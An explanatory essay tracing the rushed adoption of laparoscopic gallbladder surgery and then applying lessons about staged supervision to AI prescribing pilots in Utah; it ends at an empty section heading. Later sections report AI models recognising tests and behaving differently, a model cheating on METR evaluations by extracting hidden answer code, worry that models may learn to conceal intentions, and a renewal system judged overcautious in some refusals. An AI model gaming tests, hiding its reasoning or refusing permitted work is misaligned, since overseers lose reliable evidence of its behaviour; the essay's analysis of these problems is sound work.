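An experienced surgeon can become a beginner again when an operation changes. This happened to most American general surgeons around 1990. They had learned to remove gallbladders through a long cut in the abdomen, and within about three years most had switched to operating through a few small holes while watching a video screen. Attending surgeons had never done the new operation, so they could not teach it to residents or judge one another's attempts.

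### The first operations and the rush to copy them

Gallstones can be very painful. Open surgery to remove the gallbladder was safe but left a three-to-six-inch scar and kept patients from normal life for weeks. In the laparoscopic version, the surgeon works with a camera and long instruments through three or four half-inch cuts, and patients recover within about a week. But she sees a flat picture and can't feel the organs with her fingers. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, consider the loss of touch the main reason the technique is hard to learn.

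*Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”* (Tang, 2020) traces the operation to Philippe Mouret, a surgeon at a private clinic in Lyon. He had learned laparoscopy while training in gynecology and had done about 8,000 laparoscopies before he first removed a gallbladder this way in March 1987. The next morning his patient was upset because she saw no scar and thought he hadn't operated. When he showed a video in Paris in 1988, some surgeons called it disgraceful. Their objection had some merit, because the open operation already cured gallstones at little risk.

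Americans were keener. Jacques Périssat, a professor in Bordeaux, brought a video to the April 1989 meeting of the surgical society SAGES. SAGES had turned down his paper, so he played the video at a trade booth, where surgeons crowded around. When they asked him for lessons, he declined because he thought they needed long training in laparoscopy first. Eddie Joe Reddick and Douglas Olsen, two surgeons in Nashville, did offer courses, and by February 1990 Reddick claimed to have trained more than 500 surgeons.

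Most courses lasted one to three days. An insurer's medical director described them in the Los Angeles Times' *Danger on the Cutting Edge* (1992): "You operate on four pigs. If they live, you graduate." In Nashville, two days of lectures and practice on pigs cost $3,000. Elsewhere, surgeons practiced by picking seeds out of cantaloupes or skinning pieces of chicken. U.S. Surgical, an instrument maker, paid for the empty places on one course and had its sales force recruit doctors.

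Surgeons had commercial reasons to adopt the operation quickly. Hospitals advertised it, and some patients put off surgery or traveled to another state to get it, so a surgeon who waited could lose patients to surgeons elsewhere. In *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States*, Escarce and colleagues (1995) found in a national survey that 81 percent of surgeons had adopted it by early 1992. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1991) reports that an expert panel judged the operation safe and effective that year, but also that no trial had compared it with open surgery and almost nothing had been published about its complications.

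### Why nobody could certify anybody

Graduated entrustment needs a supervisor who can already do the task. The leaders of SAGES tried to produce such supervisors by having members of their board learn from the pioneers and then train academic surgeons, who would go home and train everyone else. But surgeons didn't wait for this training. John Bagnato did Mississippi's first laparoscopic gallbladder removal in December 1989, hoped to be teaching by March, and had reportedly trained 100 surgeons by the summer.

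Tang cites a survey of surgeons who took up the operation in 1989 or early 1990. Thirty-five percent performed it before they had ever assisted a more experienced colleague with one, and 58 percent had no such colleague helping them the first time they performed it.

Hospitals could have stopped this by refusing privileges. But the committees that grant privileges often included the surgeons who wanted to do the operation, or their close colleagues, and a hospital that refused would lose patients. In one New York case, a surgeon injured the bowel of a 42-year-old woman. The hospital had no information that the surgeon had trained in laparoscopy, and it did not set requirements for the operation until five months later.

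Périssat noticed that surgeons who had done 3,000 open operations knew the anatomy so well that they thought they could do the laparoscopic operation right away. Their experience still helped in an emergency, because they could open the patient when they got lost. A National Institutes of Health (NIH) consensus panel wanted only surgeons capable of the open operation to attempt the laparoscopic one. The panel's *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1992) calls switching to open surgery sound judgment, not a complication.

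### Did residents overtake their teachers?

There is little evidence that residents overtook their attendings, though one might expect young residents who had grown up with video games to learn the operation faster. One expert did tell the Los Angeles Times that some surgeons, particularly older ones, couldn't do the operation and shouldn't try.

*The laparoscopic learning curve* (Lekawa, Shapiro and colleagues, 1995) compared the first 47 operations by two senior attendings, who assisted each other, with 46 early operations by residents. According to Gibbs and Auerbach, the chief residents had about as many complications as the attendings, although the residents' patients were more complicated and the attendings had far more operating experience. So the attendings' years of open surgery gave them no obvious advantage. This doesn't show that the residents knew more, and 93 operations are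 too few to reveal a difference in serious injuries. The attendings had also started when the operation was new to the hospital, so the residents may have been taught by surgeons who had already made the beginners' mistakes.

A larger study of practicing surgeons found no significant relation between a surgeon's age and how fast she learned. Attendings and residents seem to have mostly been beginners together. The people who knew more were often in another specialty. Several general surgeons practiced with the gynecologists at their hospitals and asked them to assist at their first gallbladder operations. A gynecologist could tell whether the surgeon was handling the camera well, but had little reason to know the anatomy around the liver. Better evidence of juniors knowing more comes from robotic surgery, where Beane found attendings who asked residents for advice.

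### The injuries

Bile flows from the liver to the gut through the common bile duct. A short side branch, the cystic duct, connects this main duct to the gallbladder. The surgeon has to cut the side branch and leave the main duct alone, but on a screen she can easily mistake one for the other. *Prognostication of Learning Curve on Surgical Management of Vasculobiliary Injuries after Cholecystectomy* cites evidence that patients' quality of life is still reduced ten years after a damaged duct is successfully repaired.

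In April 1991, the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of surgeons from academic and private hospitals, published results for 1,518 laparoscopic operations. Tang reports that 0.5 percent of patients had a bile duct injury, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent in open surgery. The rate was 2.2 percent among the first 13 patients of each surgical group and 0.1 percent among later patients. These percentages amount to only about seven injuries, so the exact rates are uncertain. Complications of all kinds affected 5.1 percent of patients, fewer than in several series of open operations, so a study that counted only total complications would have missed the higher rate of bile duct injury.

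Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, followed 55 surgeons from the same club through 8,839 operations. Thirteen of the surgeons caused 15 bile duct injuries, about 90 percent of them within a surgeon's first 30 cases. In their fitted model, the risk of an injury was 1.7 percent at a surgeon's first case and 0.17 percent at the fiftieth. Experience with the operation was the only factor that significantly predicted an injury.

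The curve is based on only fifteen injuries. Surgeons who injured a patient early may also have given up the operation, which would make practice look more effective than it was. But a Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite found a similar drop in the injury rate, from 1.3 percent among surgeons with fewer than 50 cases to 0.35 percent among those with more. Practice didn't remove the risk, since some of the Belgian injuries happened to patients of surgeons who had done more than 100 operations.

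The next table compares rates over time. The figure for open surgery comes from *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*. Two large American counts followed the early series. Deziel, Millikan and colleagues (1993) surveyed heads of surgery for *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, and MacFadyen and colleagues reviewed cases from 1989 to 1995 for *Bile duct injury after laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. The recent rates come from national studies cited in *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy* and from the range for large studies that Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues (2024) give in *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

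| Operations | Bile duct injuries (percent) |
|---|---|
| Open surgery, before the change | Under 0.2 |
| Southern Surgeons Club, 1,518 cases | 0.5 |
| Survey of US heads of surgery, 77,604 cases | 0.6 |
| US cases from 1989 to 1995, 114,005 cases | 0.50 |
| Later US cohort, injuries needing surgery only | 0.23 |
| Sweden, 55,134 cases | 0.3 |
| Range in large studies, as of 2024 | 0.08–0.3 |

The injury rate at least doubled and has since fallen, though perhaps not to its earlier level. Researchers define an injury in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Bidarmaghz and colleagues write that today's injuries may be more severe than those from the era of open surgery.

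Patients also gained a lot. In Maryland, the death rate for gallbladder removal fell from 0.84 percent in 1989 to 0.56 percent in 1992, according to The Gray Sheet's *Cholecystectomy Mortality Rate in Maryland Drops 33%*. Part of the drop may be because healthier people, who would have put off the open operation, now agreed to surgery. *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that the number of gallbladder removals in New York rose by 21 percent.

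### Rules, proctors and skill tests

New York hospitals reported 128 incidents with the operation between the fall of 1990 and March 1992, six of them fatal. One surgeon, who had learned the technique in a one-day seminar, punctured a 66-year-old woman's aorta, and she bled to death. In June 1992 the state's health department told hospitals to let surgeons perform the operation on their own only after they had assisted at five and then performed ten under the supervision of someone who already had privileges.

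In its 1990 guidelines, SAGES said only that supervised first cases "may be desirable". The NIH panel urged proper training and credentials in September 1992, and SAGES approved stricter guidelines the next month. By the time the panel met, more than 15,000 surgeons had received some training and about 80 percent of gallbladder removals were laparoscopic, so many surgeons had already done their most dangerous cases.

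Supervision would probably have helped. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study in which eight surgeons did ten supervised operations in training, and eight others had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, 0.5 percent of the first group's patients had major complications, compared with 2 percent of the second group's. The study was small and relied on the surgeons' own reports.

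Proctors, experienced surgeons who watch a colleague's first cases, were scarce at the start, but their number could have grown quickly. Suppose 20 surgeons were qualified in spring 1989 and each could take four others a year through New York's 15 cases. If everyone who qualified then did the same, the number would grow fivefold each year and pass 15,000 in just over four years. On these invented numbers, waiting for proctors might have delayed the operation by a year or so. More patients would have had the open operation in the meantime, with its longer recovery, and no one had the power to make surgeons across the country wait.

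Simulators were another way around the shortage, because an examiner does not need to be an expert to time a surgeon cutting and tying knots inside a training box and count her errors. SAGES later combined such exercises with a written exam in a test called Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, and the American Board of Surgery made passing it a condition of certification.

A surgeon can handle the instruments skillfully and still cut the wrong duct, because most of these injuries come from misreading the anatomy. The best evidence for a skills test would be that surgeons who score well injure fewer patients, but detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.4 to 0.2 percent would take about 12,000 patients in each group. Gibbs and Auerbach, writing when simulators were new, found too little evidence to prefer any one method of training. Skill also doesn't carry over fully between operations.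 Surgeons needed about 15 to 20 cases to become proficient at removing gallbladders, but those who then took up a laparoscopic operation for acid reflux needed another 25 to 30.

### Judging surgeons by their results

Patients' results eventually revealed what supervisors couldn't judge. A patient with a cut bile duct usually becomes obviously ill within days or weeks and returns to a hospital. Often a specialist at another hospital repairs the duct, someone who had no part in the first operation and no reason to play down the injury. Surgeons at leading academic centers noticed that they were seeing many more of these patients. They knew the injury had been rare in open surgery, so they could tell that something was wrong.

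Surgeons often missed injuries while operating. In the survey by Deziel and colleagues, they recognized half of the bile duct injuries only afterward.

Results showed that beginners as a group were dangerous, but they were little help in judging any one surgeon. In the study by Moore and Bennett, 42 of the 55 surgeons had no bile duct injuries. A surgeon whose risk of causing one is 1 percent per operation has a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of completing her first 30 operations without an injury. To be 95 percent confident that her risk is below 0.5 percent, a hospital would need about 600 operations in a row without an injury.

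Results are more informative about common failures. Molloy, Archer and colleagues, in *Cholangiography During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, studied 97 attempts to x-ray the bile ducts during surgery. They kept a running total:

*S*ₙ = Σ(*X*ᵢ − *X*₀)

Here *X*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and *X*₀ is the acceptable failure rate, in this case 0.05. Each failure adds 0.95 to the total and each success subtracts 0.05. The total climbs while more than one attempt in 20 fails, then levels off once the team reaches the standard. If a hospital tracked bile duct injuries this way, with an acceptable rate of 0.2 percent, it would take 499 operations without an injury to cancel out one injury, so a surgeon might wait years to find out whether their injury rate was acceptable.

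Registries were useful because they pooled records. The American College of Surgeons' *Statement on Laparoscopic and Thoracoscopic Procedures* urged every hospital to keep a record of each surgeon's experience. At McGill University in Montreal, surgeons recorded 1,278 operations by 12 colleagues to see when their learning curves flattened. They then ran a randomized trial comparing laparoscopic surgery with open surgery through a small incision, and admitted only surgeons who had done at least 30 laparoscopic procedures. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant the trial couldn't measure the harm done by beginners.

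### If the harm had been slow, rare or hidden

Suppose a cut bile duct had caused no symptoms for five years. American surgeons removed about 600,000 gallbladders in 1991. If 80 percent of these operations had been laparoscopic and 0.3 percent of those patients had suffered an extra injury, surgeons would have caused about 1,400 extra injuries a year, or 7,000 before the first patients fell ill. Surgeons would also have learned more slowly, because they would not have known which of their operations had gone wrong. Laparoscopic hernia repair was already spreading in 1992, and a surgeon at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles warned that nobody knew how often the hernias would come back.

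If the injury had been ten times rarer, the Southern Surgeons Club would have had about an even chance of finding none in its 1,518 patients. It might then have reported that the operation was as safe as open surgery, and beginners would have had no reason to look for supervision.

Harm can also stay hidden because nobody counts it. New York required hospitals to report injuries. Patients in California suffered the same injuries, but the Los Angeles Times found that California and other states had no similar reporting system, so California had no comparable count to act on.

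Even in New York, officials could act only after patients had been hurt. Moore and Bennett estimated that a surgeon's first patient faced ten times the risk that the fiftieth did. Few of those first patients knew it. Robert Fitzgibbons, a surgeon in Omaha, asked how any useful new procedure could spread if surgeons had to tell patients "we're doing our first one". When Robert Brook, a well-known researcher on the quality of medical care, needed his gallbladder out, doctors at UCLA told him that they were still learning and sent him to more experienced surgeons at Cedars-Sinai. He ate a big dinner hours after the operation. Mariette Sinia's lawyer said her surgeon didn't tell her that she was his first laparoscopic gallbladder patient. He allegedly injured her bile duct and took a week to realize it. Two years later, she still had severe pain and difficulty walking.

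## How is staged autonomy being applied to AI systems?

General surgeons took up laparoscopic surgery before anyone had decided how a beginner should qualify. Some educators and regulators want to decide this earlier for AI systems, using staged autonomy, an approach borrowed from medicine. People check everything a system does at first, then check less as evidence about it accumulates. Utah has been trying this with prescriptions since January 2026.

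### Proposals modeled on residency and licensing

Olle ten Cate, who devised entrustable professional activities (EPAs), has helped extend the idea to software. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 paper by Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues, proposes that medical educators decide task by task how far to trust an AI tool. The tasks include screening medical school applications and appraising the feedback that trainees receive. Educators would judge the tool on the three qualities in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust: ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). An entrustment scale made for AI would then help them decide how large a role to give the tool.

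Ability is the easiest of these to test. A school could have the tool and its admissions committee score the same 500 applications and compare the results. But a tool could match the committee perfectly by copying its members' prejudices, so a high score for ability wouldn't show that the tool is benevolent.

In November 2025, Eric Bressman and three colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that clinical AI be licensed much as states license doctors. The plan is summarized in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania institute where Bressman is a fellow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device, an approach that works best when one manufacturer makes a product for one narrow job. With generative AI, one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and a third may add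 a plug-in, so it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

Under the proposal, a system would first pass an "AI national board examination" that tests defined competencies. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system. Its license would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant it narrower privileges and withdraw them. Regulators would retest it every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require a patch or suspend its license.

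This is stricter in one respect than the treatment of doctors, who are rarely retested every year. Local privileges also make sense, since even a heart surgeon's results can differ between hospitals. The liability rule may be the most useful part, because it would give developers a reason not to ask for autonomy too early. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk work, but developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy in low-risk work.

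Utah is considering something similar. The state's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists a state-monitored "digital residency" among four possible long-term models. In the slides, the state also asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

### Utah's first two renewal pilots

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can together relax a rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office signed a contract with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved program of its kind in the country.

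A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is working. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but the 191 drugs it can renew range from melatonin to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

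The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is signed despite its title, sets out three stages of physician review for an AI system that renews prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, which resembles what the ACGME calls oversight. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the system as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

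According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. Case specificity in doctors suggests this change is wise, because under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills could have let the system advance for antidepressants too. If the groups match the nine or more drug classes in the contract, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced.

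Doctronic's own earlier evidence came from planning treatment for new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a two-year-old prescription is still safe. The company's proposal cites a study, co-written by its founders, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits.

A second company, Legion Health, has a system that renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and must send a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must agree with physicians on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out. It must then agree with them on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows.

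### Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early results that the state published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. According to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9 percent. A second physician then reviewed these cases. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

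The 97 percent figure is biased upward because the second physicians saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise it. A fairer procedure would also send them some renewals that the first physician had approved. The second physicians upheld about a third of the objections (3 of the 9 percentage points), whereas we would expect only about 9 percent to be upheld if the objections had been arbitrary. So the first physicians probably found some real gaps, unless the second physicians were deferring to them.

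The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may be as reluctant to fail their employer's product as attendings are to fail a resident they like. The state has begun an independent review. But like an attending who hears about a patient by phone, an independent physician who sees only what the system collected won't know what was missed. If the system never asks about fainting, the record won't mention it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

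Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98 percent test on either figure, though Legion handles fewer drugs and may count disagreements differently. The test may also be hard for any system to pass. According to the slides, reviewers agree with Doctronic's system about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful physicians disagree on 5 percent of renewals, no system can agree with both 98 percent of the time.

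The system declined to renew in 28 percent of cases, and physicians thought it was overcautious in about three in ten of those. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their pills, but the reviews so far would then be of an older version.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

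### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. It also notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed.

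This answers the worry about patients in April, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when a renewal can reach a patient before any physician has seen it. How worrying that is depends on how refills are handled now. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks about side effects every time might catch problems that a busy doctor misses. Comparing its patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way would test this better than agreement rates do.

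It is also unclear how much the responsible physician has at stake. Each renewal carries a physician's name. Under Doctronic's contract, the licensing division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber, although the office says that licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the company must insure itself or carry malpractice cover. An attending who signs for a resident's work without looking at it has no promise that such rules will go unenforced, so she has more reason to check the work.

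### New prescriptions and an automatic step back

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to patients who had no earlier prescription. HealthDay (2026) reports that Utah is the first state to allow this. The patient scans her face and enters her medical history, and the software scores her acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions in weekly batches after they are issued, and from then on checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month. Nolla met with the medical board before winning approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

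In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Such tests can show whether the software grades acne well, but they may not show whether real patients will mention a pregnancy, which should block the prescription.

The office's rules for this kind of pilot are stricter than they appear in the press accounts. Two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95 percent agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires handing the patient to a person. The office asks for this record across "hundreds of cases", which seems inconsistent with an initial stage of 100 patients.

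The system also returns automatically to full physician review when the company reports a severe adverse event, which it must do within 24 hours. Hospitals rarely return a doctor to close supervision, though Yale New Haven did this with some of the 18 clinicians whose tests showed serious deficits. But the AI system's rule depends on somebody noticing the event and the company reporting it. A gradual decline in quality would have to show up in the monthly checks.

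Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots that Utah announced the same day. August AI will refill existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises for women. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
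| Task | Renewals, 191 drugs at launch | Renewals, psychiatric drugs | New prescriptions, 8 acne drugs |
| Reviewed before issue | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Then checked monthly | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
| Agreement required | No figure in contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

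### How much can 250 cases show?

To pass its 98 percent test, Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests. That is a rate of 1.6 percent, but the true rate could be higher if the system was lucky. With a true rate of about 3.6 percent, it would still have a 1-in-20 chance of doing this well.

For harm, the hope is to see no cases at all. If each renewal harms a patient with probability *p*, the chance of *n* renewals without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a rule of thumb:

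highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / *n*

| Result | Highest plausible true rate (one-sided 95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 4 disagreements in 250 | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| No harm in 500 cases | 0.6% |
| No harm in 1,250 cases | 0.24% |
| No harm in 30,000 cases | 0.01% |

So if Legion finished both stages without harming anyone, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 400. That would be acceptable for an acne cream that causes redness, but for a drug that can cause internal bleeding, a state might want to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 cases without harm.

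These limits rest on four doubtful assumptions: that cases are independent, that future patients resemble past ones, that the system doesn't change, and that someone would notice any harm. Doctronic's patients often return for second and third prescriptions, and ten renewals for one healthy man are weaker evidence than one renewal each for ten people. A patient who bleeds six weeks later may go to a hospital where staff have never heard of the pilot.

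A system whose true disagreement rate was 3 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of passing Legion's 250-case review, which takes place before renewals are issued, but almost no chance of passing the later 1,000-case review. By the end of the later review, though, about 30 patients would have received renewals that a physician questioned. This is acceptable if the physician can phone them the next day and undo the mistake, so retrospective review suits drugs that cause harm slowly.

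Monthly sampling is better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose a company issues 2,000 renewals a month, one in 1,000 is harmful, and physicians review a random 10 percent. They have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful renewal that month. They would do better to review every blood thinner renewal and very few antihistamine renewals. The state could also match all the renewals against hospital admissions to look for serious harm in every patient instead of one in ten.

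## Where does the comparison with AI systems fail, and what could repair it?

Doctors must learn to assess AI output "as they would a junior colleague's work", according to McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PACE*, a proposed AI curriculum for medical training. This is good advice if AI systems resemble junior colleagues in the ways that make supervision work. An attending can reasonably give a resident more independence over time because six things are usually true:

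1. The attending can recognize good work.
2. The work she observes is representative of the rest.
3. The resident's competence carries over from one task to another in ways people are used to.
4. The resident changes slowly.
5. The resident has something to lose.
6. Each of the resident's mistakes harms one patient.

None of these statements is completely true of residents either. Attendings disagree about what good work is, and residents change how they work when an attending is watching. An imperfect match is therefore no reason to reject the comparison. Its usefulness depends on how much less true each statement is of an AI system, and whether anything can make up for the difference.

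### Can the supervisor recognize good work?

An attending needn't be better at a task than the resident she supervises, because judging work is often easier than doing it. For example, she may miss a small growth in the bowel but recognize it at once when the resident points it out.

Residents do come to surpass their teachers, but usually by modest margins and years after anyone stopped supervising them. If a surgeon becomes the best in her region at gastric bypass, other bypass surgeons can still watch a video of her operating and see that she is good. Her patients' results also count as evidence, as they did when laparoscopic surgery was too new for surgeons to judge one another's technique. Some of the attendings Beane met knew less about the surgical robot than their residents did, but surgeons in other departments knew more than either group.

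An AI system may be better than its supervisors from its first day, at many tasks at once and by a margin they can't estimate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access could have copied its better answers, so they must have either failed to get those answers from it or failed to recognize them, but the trial didn't test which. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later trials in which AI help improved doctors' scores, but doctors using AI still didn't clearly beat AI alone.

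Human experts, however, gave GPT-4 its score of 92 percent, using a rubric and not knowing who had written the answers. People with a rubric and plenty of time can judge work that a doctor in the middle of a case can't. So as systems improve, the supervisor on duty will probably be the first to lose the ability to judge them, followed by the specialists and eventually perhaps everyone.

Suppose an AI system is usually right when it disagrees with the attending physician who supervises it, and it recommends taking a patient off a drug that every guideline supports. If a resident suggested this, the attending's disagreement would be good evidence that he was wrong. Her disagreement with the system is much weaker evidence, so she can't tell whether the recommendation is a justified exception or a dangerous mistake. If she overrules the system, her patients lose the benefit of its better judgment,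 but if she always defers to it, nobody is supervising it. She also can't correct its mistakes, because she can't identify them.

Her ratings would also start to measure how convincing the system's output is, and averaging more of them wouldn't correct this. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 doctors, nearly all of them past residency, an AI assistant that cites sources for its answers to questions about skin disease. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But sometimes a doctor had the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. In those cases, doctors who thought the citations didn't support the wrong answer kept their own 23 times out of 25, while those who thought the citations did support it kept their own only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small,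 and a doctor whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the citations generously. Attendings make much the same mistake when they trust a resident because he presents a case fluently.

### Does tested work stand for untested work?

Some AI models can recognize tests, so their good behavior during a test may not continue afterwards. An attending has a milder version of this problem with a resident who is more careful while being watched.

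An AI system's competence is also harder to extrapolate from one case to another. Doctors are uneven too, but a training program can often guess where a resident's gaps are from the patients she has seen, and it can assume that someone who handles difficult problems has mastered the basics. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians view AI-supported diagnosis, found that language models could suggest plausible rare diseases from limited information. Yet for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure, a model suggested infusing a large volume of fluid, which a failing heart may not be able to pump. A resident who knew the rare diseases would almost certainly know that risk.

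Exam results can mislead in the same way. Chanda and colleagues tested several models without access to outside sources. Gemma 3 scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, but 40 points lower on free-text questions written from case reports newer than the models' training data. Lucky guesses may partly explain why the multiple-choice gap was smaller, but a hospital that compared the two models by exam score would have underestimated how far apart they were.

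Even within one kind of work, testers may not know what a score means. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

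| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the highest is based partly on work the model didn't do. A competency committee would face a similar problem if it learned that a resident had seen some of the exam answers in advance, and it would worry about her honesty as well as her knowledge. METR turned to other evidence, as a committee might, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

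### Updates, sanctions and copies

A resident's evaluations from March are a good guide to how she will work in April, but an AI system's past results may not predict how it will perform after an update. A developer can replace the system overnight and keep its name, and the new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well. How far the old evidence still applies depends on what changed, which a hospital usually can't see. Even a small change can matter if it affects the task directly, as it would if Doctronic tuned its system to approve more prescription renewals.

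Between updates, an AI system can be more consistent than a resident, because a fixed model doesn't get tired on a night shift or lose skills during a research fellowship. That advantage would disappear if the system kept learning while it treated patients. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) review work toward such systems in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, but call them an aspiration.

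A resident who invents an examination finding risks her career, and she knows this even when nobody is watching. An AI system has no license or salary to lose. Its developer can penalize bad behavior in training, but this changes the system instead of deterring it, and may not change it as intended. METR praised OpenAI for not penalizing what the model wrote in its step-by-step reasoning, because doing so could push a model to conceal its intentions. METR also warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might only have become better at evading detection.

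Courts and regulators can still punish people and companies. Sánchez mentions a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. But several parties share responsibility for an AI system, so each may expect another to catch a problem.

Copies of a system also share its errors. A resident who tends to miss sepsis endangers her own patients, but other residents have different weaknesses. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns doctors of sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognized how poorly it performed, because each saw only one alert at a time.

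Buying systems from different companies helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if different companies had built them.

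### What AI does to its supervisors

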